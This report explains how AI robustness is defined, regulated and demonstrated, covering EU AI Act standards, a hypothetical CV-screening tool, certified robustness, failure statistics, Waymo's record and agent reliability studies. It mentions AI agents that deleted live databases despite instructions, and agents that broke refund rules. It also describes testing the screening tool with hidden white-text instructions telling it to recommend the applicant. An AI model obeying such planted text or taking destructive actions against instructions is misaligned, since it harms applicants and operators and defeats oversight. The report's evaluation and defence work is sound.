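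Other parts of the Act depend on purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to its recitals, the ban covers providers if they intend the system to make such images, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the providers have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. A company can therefore break the rule even if it never wanted its image generator to make these images. Users break the rule only if they use a system for this purpose, and accidental generation doesn't count.

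### Why high-risk systems have more time

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15, through Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already had their own safety laws.

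The stated reason is that technical standards, other guidance and national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to comply with an open-ended requirement before anyone had explained how, and in some countries before there was an authority to ask.

The amendment also clarifies an exemption for existing products. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years on this basis. The exemption suits a lift better than an AI system, which can start to perform badly without any change in its design.

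Article 15 does not apply directly to some products, such as a car camera that reads speed-limit signs. Cars, aircraft and now machinery have their own safety laws, and the EU is to add equivalent rules to those. If a product falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's security requirements can also count as meeting Article 15's.

### How far the standards have got

Harmonised standards are European technical standards that "translate legal requirements into technical specifications", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They are voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A provider that doesn't follow one has to make its own case that its system's robustness is appropriate.

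In May 2023, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft could skip its final vote if the earlier public enquiry had a positive outcome. They would then deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first edition of a standard could come out with known problems.

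| Standard | Subject | Part of the AI Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Article 17 | Reference published on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15, paragraph 5 | Draft submitted to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Article 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Article 15 | Project begun on 4 August 2026, no draft listed that month |

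EN 18286 is the only one of the four standards that is finished. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. It covers how a company organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Following it is evidence that a company has taken care, but because the standard supports Article 17, on quality management, it creates no presumption that the company's product is robust. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says that the standard "changes everything".

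The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, deals more directly with what a system does. It requires providers to identify their system's vulnerabilities, choose measures against them and test the results. The tests include attempts to corrupt the training data, to cause errors with specially designed inputs and to extract confidential information. According to the draft, no provider can eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. CEN plans to publish the standard in January 2027.

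The standard on accuracy and robustness is harder to trace because its number has changed. It was once Part 2 of a series called the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229-2, and a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still uses that number. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as transparency and had no part on accuracy or robustness. The next month, DIN, Germany's standards body, opened separate projects for the two subjects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5, and a companion DIN record lists accuracy as Part 4. One DIN entry for the old Part 2 has a title about accuracy and robustness but a summary about transparency.

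Robustness was one of the least advanced subjects in August 2026, although the EU had called for it since 2018. The new projects may reuse text from the old draft, but the standard would have to be finished well before December 2027 to be much use to companies preparing for that date.

### How other frameworks treat robustness

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats one of them, "valid and reliable", as the base for the others. A system is valid if evidence shows that it is fit for its intended use. The reasoning is that explaining a system well or protecting people's privacy cannot make it trustworthy if it does its job badly. For example, a clear explanation of a sepsis score is little help to a nurse if the score is wrong.

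NIST includes robustness in this base and defines it as a system's ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. It asks organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to document how far the results hold outside the conditions of its development. The framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, which depends on the organisation, its sector and any laws that apply.

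The OECD's principle 1.4 is even more general. It sets a standard of no "unreasonable" safety risk and also calls for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that behaves in undesired ways. These are useful because they work even if nobody foresaw the problem. But a means of stopping an agent helps little unless someone can use it in time, and PocketOS's agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

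The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is the overview. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show, for instance, that changing a picture by less than a set amount cannot alter the network's answer. Part 3, which ISO/IEC circulated as a draft, covers statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of inputs but do not check every one. Engineers can use the series to help measure robustness, but they still have to decide which changes matter and how much robustness is enough.

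Functional safety standards set numerical limits on failure rates. They apply to equipment that people's safety depends on, such as the controls that stop a press when a worker reaches into it. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

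This precision carries over only partly to AI. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. A design error in software, by contrast, causes a failure every time its triggering conditions occur, so IEC 61508 deals with such errors mainly by prescribing how engineers should develop and check the software. A neural network's mistakes are more like design errors than random hardware failures. A separate ISO and IEC series on functional safety and AI, TS 22440, was still under development according to Luxembourg's July list.

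Using the numbers also takes judgement. Before engineers can look up the failure rate for level 3, somebody has to decide that the press needs level 3, based on how badly it could injure a worker, how often workers are exposed and what risk is tolerable. But once that decision is made, everyone can see what failure rate the manufacturer has to meet.

### A tool that screens CVs

A hypothetical hiring tool shows what a provider would have to decide under Article 15. The tool screens applications for warehouse supervisor jobs and recommends some to recruiters, who do not normally read the rest.

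"Robust" means little until the provider specifies what should stay stable and under which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls these "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and argues that the answers depend on the use, the data and the model. For this tool, the provider decides that qualified applicants should have a similar chance of being recommended whether they send a tidy PDF, a two-column layout or a photograph of a printed page.

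| Element | The provider's choice | Where a value judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Recommend applicants for interviews | Whether software may reject people whose applications no human has read |
| Operating conditions | German or English CVs, as ordinary files, two-column files or photographs | Whose CVs the tool has to handle |
| Metric | Share of qualified applicants the tool rejects | Who counts as qualified, and which errors matter most |
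| Threshold | At most 10 per cent in every format | How many wrong rejections are acceptable, and whether an average is enough |
| Test | 2,000 past applications in each format, plus 200 with hidden instructions | Which past applicants represent future ones |
| Monitoring rule | Recruiters read 400 random rejected applications each quarter and investigate if 18 or more are qualified | How long a fault may continue before someone has to act |

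Two recruiters independently read the 2,000 past applications and agree that 500 of the applicants are qualified. The tool rejects 40 of these 500 (8 per cent) when it reads ordinary PDFs, 45 (9 per cent) when the CVs are in the two-column layout, and 75 (15 per cent) when they are photographs.

The tool fails because of the photographs. Suppose one applicant in ten sends a photograph and the rest send ordinary PDFs. The average would be 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.7 per cent, and the tool would pass if the threshold applied to the average. No engineering fact determines whether the threshold should apply to the average or to each file type separately. The average is a reasonable measure for an employer who wants to fill vacancies, but it does not help a qualified applicant who has only a phone.

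The provider could improve the software that reads text from photographs, pass all photographed CVs to a person, or loosen the tool's criteria for them. Suppose loosening the criteria reduces wrong rejections to 9 per cent but sends recruiters 300 more unqualified applications, which take 25 hours to read at five minutes each. The employer, who is the provider's customer, pays for those hours, while wrong rejections harm the applicants.

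The provider's easiest response is to declare that the tool is not intended for photographs, which would let it pass without any improvement. The Act limits this because providers must also consider foreseeable misuse, and applicants can be expected to keep sending photographs. Still, a narrow description of the intended use can make a fragile product look robust.

The provider uses hidden instructions to test the tool's resistance to attack. An applicant might hide an instruction to the language model to recommend them, using white text on a white background. The provider adds such text to 200 applications that the tool had correctly rejected, and requires the tool to still reject at least 198. Setting that limit also requires a judgement about how much cheating is tolerable.

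The monitoring rule is based on the test results. With ordinary PDFs, the tool recommended 600 of the 2,000 applicants and rejected 1,400, of whom 40 were qualified. A random sample of 400 rejected applications should contain about 11 qualified people. If the tool wrongly rejected 15 per cent of qualified applicants and still recommended as many unqualified people, the sample should contain about 21. An alarm set at 18 qualified people would usually catch this change without too many false alarms. Reading rejected applications also helps with the feedback loop, because no other part of the process can reveal the tool's mistakes about people nobody interviewed.

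### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Critics object that the open wording of Article 15 leaves such judgements to unelected people. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the AI standards in 2025. IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* quotes her office's explanation that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems so as to protect fundamental rights. Private organisations are therefore making political as well as technical choices.

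The European Ombudsman asked the Commission how it would review the substance of the standards, whether it had the expertise to do so, and whether it might replace deficient ones with its own "common specifications". On 27 November 2026 she asked it to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

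If the standards are also vague, the provider makes the choice. *Lost in Vagueness* criticises the planned standards for focusing on general requirements for all sectors, although the Commission had asked for technical options that providers could match to a system's purpose. For most hiring tools, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The company in the example could therefore choose the 10 per cent threshold, run the test and declare that its own product had passed.

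One argument against fixed numbers is that they would not suit AI's many different uses. Wrongly rejecting 10 per cent of qualified job applicants may be tolerable if human recruiters reject more, but a lift door that fails to detect 10 per cent of passengers is not. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that it may be impossible to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It recommends that standards instead specify how providers should choose metrics, under what conditions they should test, and what evidence they need to justify their choices.

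The JRC researchers share some of the critics' concerns. They warn against requirements that are "overly abstract or open", and point out that existing international standards tend to protect the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect individuals. The cybersecurity draft still partly reflects this focus on organisations. One of its notes, based on an older security standard, describes risk as the potential for harm "to an organization", although the draft's introduction also mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

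The reply is a good argument against setting a single number for all high-risk AI, but not against setting numbers for particular uses. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards, with general requirements at the top and more specific ones below. A layer for hiring tools could state which CV formats to test and require results for each format instead of an average. It could also set a maximum rate of wrong rejections, or at least require providers to publish the maximum they chose. Under the Act as it stands, the provider gives the employer the declared accuracy with the instructions for use. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but the Act does not expressly entitle the applicant to the threshold or the test results.

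## How can robustness be demonstrated?

After choosing a threshold, the hiring tool's provider has to show that the tool meets it. Providers can use four kinds of evidence: tests under chosen disturbances, mathematical proofs, counts of trials without a failure, and records of the system in use. Even excellent evidence of one kind may not reveal a failure that another kind would.

### Average-case and worst-case error

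Suppose the makers of the speed-sign camera photograph 1,000 signs and alter each picture in 20 ways, such as by adding rain, glare, dirt or motion blur. The camera misreads 300 of the 20,000 altered pictures, so its average-case error is 1.5 per cent. If the 20 conditions are equally common on the road, this is a fair estimate of how often the camera will misread signs under those conditions.

The worst-case error is the share of signs that the camera misreads under at least one of the permitted changes. If the 300 misread pictures show 300 different signs, the worst-case error is 30 per cent. If they show the same 15 signs, each misread in all 20 conditions, it is only 1.5 per cent. In symbols,

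average-case error = average over all signs of [share of changes δ in S for which f(x + δ) ≠ y]

worst-case error = average over all signs of [maximum over δ in S of 1(f(x + δ) ≠ y)]

where x is the original picture, y is the true speed limit, S is the set of permitted changes, and f(x + δ) is the camera's reading after change δ. The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the reading is wrong and 0 if it is right. Taking the maximum means that a single harmful change is enough to count the sign as a failure.

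Average-case error is more useful for measuring robustness to weather, because rain falls on easy and difficult road signs alike. Attackers can test several stickers beforehand and use the one that works, so worst-case error is more useful for measuring robustness to them.

The choice of S largely decides the result. If glare caused 200 of the 300 errors, the makers could cut the worst-case error from 30 to 10 per cent by leaving glare out of the test, without improving the camera. Adding changes to S can never lower the worst-case error, but S can also be too large. If it includes repainting a 30 sign as an 80, a camera that reads 80 will count as wrong even though it has read the sign correctly. S should therefore contain only changes that leave the right answer the same. The formula doesn't determine which changes do, so people have to make that judgement about road signs themselves.

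Testers can try all 20 weather effects, but they can't try every small change to individual pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker may raise each value by one step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, the number of possible changes has more than 70,000 digits. Testers instead use a program to search for a harmful change. A successful search shows that the system can fail on that picture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that a failed search shows only that this particular attack found nothing. A search can therefore put a lower limit on the worst-case error, but not an upper limit.

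Builders can add the harmful pictures they find to the training data, a method called adversarial training. Cohen and colleagues described it as the most successful defence at the time among those without a formal guarantee. It can make harmful changes harder to find, but it doesn't show that none are left.

### A guarantee for every small change

Cohen and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold against every attack of a given size, including attacks nobody had invented. Their method, randomised smoothing, takes an ordinary image classifier and builds a more stable one around it:

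1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the ordinary classifier to label each noisy copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often, and use the votes to calculate p, a cautious estimate of that label's share.
4. Calculate the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

In a bell curve, a share p of the area lies to the left of the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the middle. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so no change to the picture smaller than 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

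The method works because a small change to the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The classifier labelled 90 per cent of the old cloud as, say, a 30 sign. In the worst case, the copies it got wrong all lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, after a change of size d, it will still label at least this share of the new cloud as a 30 sign:

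Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

For a change of 0.3, the share falls from 90 to about 75 per cent, so "30" still wins the vote. The share reaches 50 per cent at a change of 0.64, where another label could win. This simple formula assumes that all the other votes go to one other label. If the second most common label has at most 5 per cent of the votes, the full formula gives a radius of 0.73.

The calculation assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it can be applied to very large networks. In 2019, exact methods, which determine whether any harmful change exists, could handle only networks up to moderate size. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the guarantee covers changes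 up to a given size.

| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For changes of size 0.5, the worst-case error is therefore at most about 51 per cent, and at least 33 per cent because the classifier gets that share of unchanged pictures wrong. Protecting against larger changes requires more noise, which also hides details that the classifier needs.

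These changes are small. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A sticker that alters 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each has a size of about 12, four times the largest in the table. The guarantee is strong evidence that the model resists faint, carefully designed noise, but not that it resists stickers or snow.

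Researchers have since certified larger shares of pictures and adapted smoothing to text, where the permitted change may be a few added or replaced words. But as of 2026, such a certificate covers only a defined set of changes around a particular input, and it can show that an answer is stable but not that it is correct. The set would also be hard to define for a chatbot, because users can rephrase a request in countless ways and a single added "not" may reverse the right answer.

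### Proofs about ordinary software

Proofs have advanced faster for conventional programs. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, used to take experts years and was impractical for most projects. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

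The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tries to crash open-source software by feeding it automatically generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never try them all. In the terms used above, the proofs establish a worst-case error of zero over all of these inputs, for one narrow definition of error.

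Language models sometimes invent things, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this matters little when they write proofs, because a separate program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker is small and has itself been verified, so engineers need to trust the checker but not the model.

They also need to trust the statement that Claude proved. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and real machines may differ from it. The proofs also don't show that the libraries do their jobs. An image library that decoded every photograph incorrectly could pass, as long as it never crashed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the precise statement of what the program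 should do. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Wayne, who teaches a widely used specification language, makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026). He writes that engineers need to come up with a property before they can verify it.

The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander did what its requirements stated, so a proof that it met them might well have succeeded without preventing the lander's crash.

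Nobody has a full specification of how a language model should behave. Its builders can write down every calculation it performs, but those calculations don't define correct behavior. "Never crashes" is easy to state precisely, while "never gives harmful medical advice" would need a definition of harmful advice that covers every question, patient and language.

Engineers can still prove things about the software around a model. For example, they might prove that an agent can't delete a live database without a person's approval. The proof would cover any command the model could produce, so it would not need a specification of the model. It could have kept PocketOS from losing a weekend, though it would not show whether the agent does its work well.

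### How many trials without a failure?

Where engineers can't prove that a failure is impossible, they can try to show that it is rare. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance should be no more than 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

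n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p. The makers of a speed-sign camera would have to test it on about 30,000 signs without an error to show that it misreads fewer than one in 10,000.

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 100 trials | 299 trials |
| Fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 trials | About 30,000 trials |
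| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the driving calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The figure of 1.09 was the US road death rate at the time. A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

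A common target in aviation is one failure in a billion hours for faults that could bring down an aircraft. Demonstrating that rate would take about 342,000 years with a single system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running continuously.

Engineers can make such targets more manageable by combining parts. If two systems fail independently, each in one hour out of 31,600, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating each rate takes only about 95,000 hours of testing, which 100 copies could complete in 40 days. But the calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly underestimate how often they fail at once. Different models may also share blind spots if they learned from similar data.

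The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Engineers can test in harder conditions to find rare faults sooner, but they must know how common those conditions are to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

The system must also stay the same, because results for one version may not hold for the next. A company that updates its software every month may never accumulate enough trials of any one version to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

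Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a failure, and Pan and colleagues note that AI has no agreed definition of one. They would count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, and a system that notices its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person as a success. By that standard, Google's eye-screening system in Thailand succeeded whenever it rejected a blurred picture, although patients might have considered that a failure.

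### Waymo's record on the road

Much of the evidence about rare failures can only come from use. The largest public record of this kind for a self-driving system belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

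| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, which favours Waymo, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

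The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 169. This smaller improvement may partly reflect how often human drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind.

The total of 271.3 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. The 275 million figure applies only if no deaths occur, and it is based on a national average that includes motorways and country roads. At that average rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately, so it includes them with serious injuries.

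The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities in it get little snow. It combines every version of the software since driverless service began, so it can't show how the latest version compares with earlier ones. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

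*Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (Hawkins) reports that some safety advocates considered an earlier edition of the data incomplete. Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed journals have published its method.

An independent study also found a large benefit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers first picked out the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

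Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though on a small sample. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, and they kept only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they considered from all companies.

The institute mainly criticizes the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies. Most public lists of AI incidents have the same gap, because they record failures but not how often people used the systems.

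### A defect that the averages missed

In October 2025, when Waymo's overall safety record already looked good, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation because one of the company's cars had passed a school bus that had stopped for children. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights or extends its stop arm. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

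Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the feature had previously worked without causing the problem. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out.

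The feature was well intended, but a change to one part of the software had made another part dangerous. Tests of the old version could not have revealed this. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

None of this appears in Waymo's crash comparison because there were no collisions. The fault could have been extremely dangerous and still left the average unchanged. In an email, NHTSA's Topka mentions a letter to Waymo that documented 19 illegal passings in Austin. By the same calculation as the 3/p rule, 19 passings without a collision rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a collision risk above about 15 per cent per passing. Even a much smaller risk would be unacceptable where children are crossing.

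The update did not end the problem. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The board has not yet determined the probable cause, but better driving software would not by itself prevent a person from giving the car a wrong answer.

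In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The update may still have made incidents rarer, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the public filing conceals the total and that Waymo reports no citations since March. To judge the update, outsiders would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

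In Waymo's defence, human drivers also pass school buses, and if its cars do so less often, they may still make children safer overall. But a software release can give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, which is a reason to look for particular defects even when average safety is good.

Waymo has had other such defects in 2026. NHTSA describes one in which a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a faster road, and another in which a car might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out freeways, where the second defect occurred. In both cases, the company restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy. The restrictions protected people without requiring the software to handle the hazard.

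Good results on fixed tests, or even on the road, are weaker evidence of robustness to hostile inputs, because defences that pass such tests often fail once attackers study them and adapt.

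## Have AI agents become more reliable as they have become more capable?

If AI models keep improving, they may eventually make so few mistakes that a separate robustness requirement becomes unnecessary. A perfect agent would succeed on every attempt, however its user worded the request, so a company that wanted robustness could wait for a better model. If that is right, agents should already be getting more reliable as they become more capable.

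The most detailed check of whether AI agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable is a study by Rabanser and colleagues. They use "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their definition of robustness includes faults and ordinary variation but not attackers, and by safety they mean only that the agent's failures do limited damage.

### Two agents that succeed 90 per cent of the time

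Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of a company's tasks. The first always completes the same 90 per cent and always fails the rest. The second has a 90 per cent chance of completing any task each time it tries. A benchmark that runs each task once would give them about the same score.

Rabanser and colleagues tell them apart by repeating each task:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

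where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. The first agent therefore has a consistency of 1, and the second has (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64.

Researchers also calculate pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a randomly chosen task. For eight attempts, this is 0.9 for the first agent and 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, for the second.

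| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Eight successes in eight attempts | 90% | 43% |
| At least one success in two attempts | 90% | 99% |

The last row shows that consistency is not always an advantage. If somebody can easily check the result and try again, the second agent is more useful, because a retry usually works. If mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, the first is better, because the company can learn which tasks not to give it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

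An agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1. Consistency, like error-incoherence, does not measure how often an agent fails, so it has to be read alongside accuracy.

The researchers estimated p from five attempts per task, which makes inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. The second agent has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding on all five attempts, and the task would then count as perfectly consistent. Its measured consistency would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

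### Robustness, predictability and safety

The consistency score also includes whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar order on each attempt, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. The researchers measure robustness by changing the conditions:

robustness = accuracy in changed conditions ÷ accuracy in ordinary conditions, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 per cent when users reword their requests scores 0.75, while one that stays at 20 per cent scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tests with reworded requests could have shown whether the Replit agent would follow its instruction not to delete the database.

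For predictability, the agent rates its confidence after each task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. One formula rewards both:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The second agent in the example can do no better than report 90 per cent every time, which gives 0.91. The first could score 1 if it recognised the tasks it always fails.

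The safety score depends on how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm the violations do. In an airline test, the rules include checking a customer's identity and not refunding more than the customer paid.

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.9 on each of the other three dimensions and causes a disaster, with the maximum severity of 1, in one task out of 100. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.90 to about 0.92. The researchers instead report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint that allows no decline.

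The safety score can mislead even on its own. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in four of 100 tasks also scores 0.99. A company choosing between these two agents would need to see frequency and severity separately.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the marking key.

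Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. The individual measures changed very unevenly:

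- Recent models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
- Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but some still did much worse when the instructions were reworded.
- Outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to attempt a task.
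- On GAIA, models did not get noticeably better at recognising which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest got worse.

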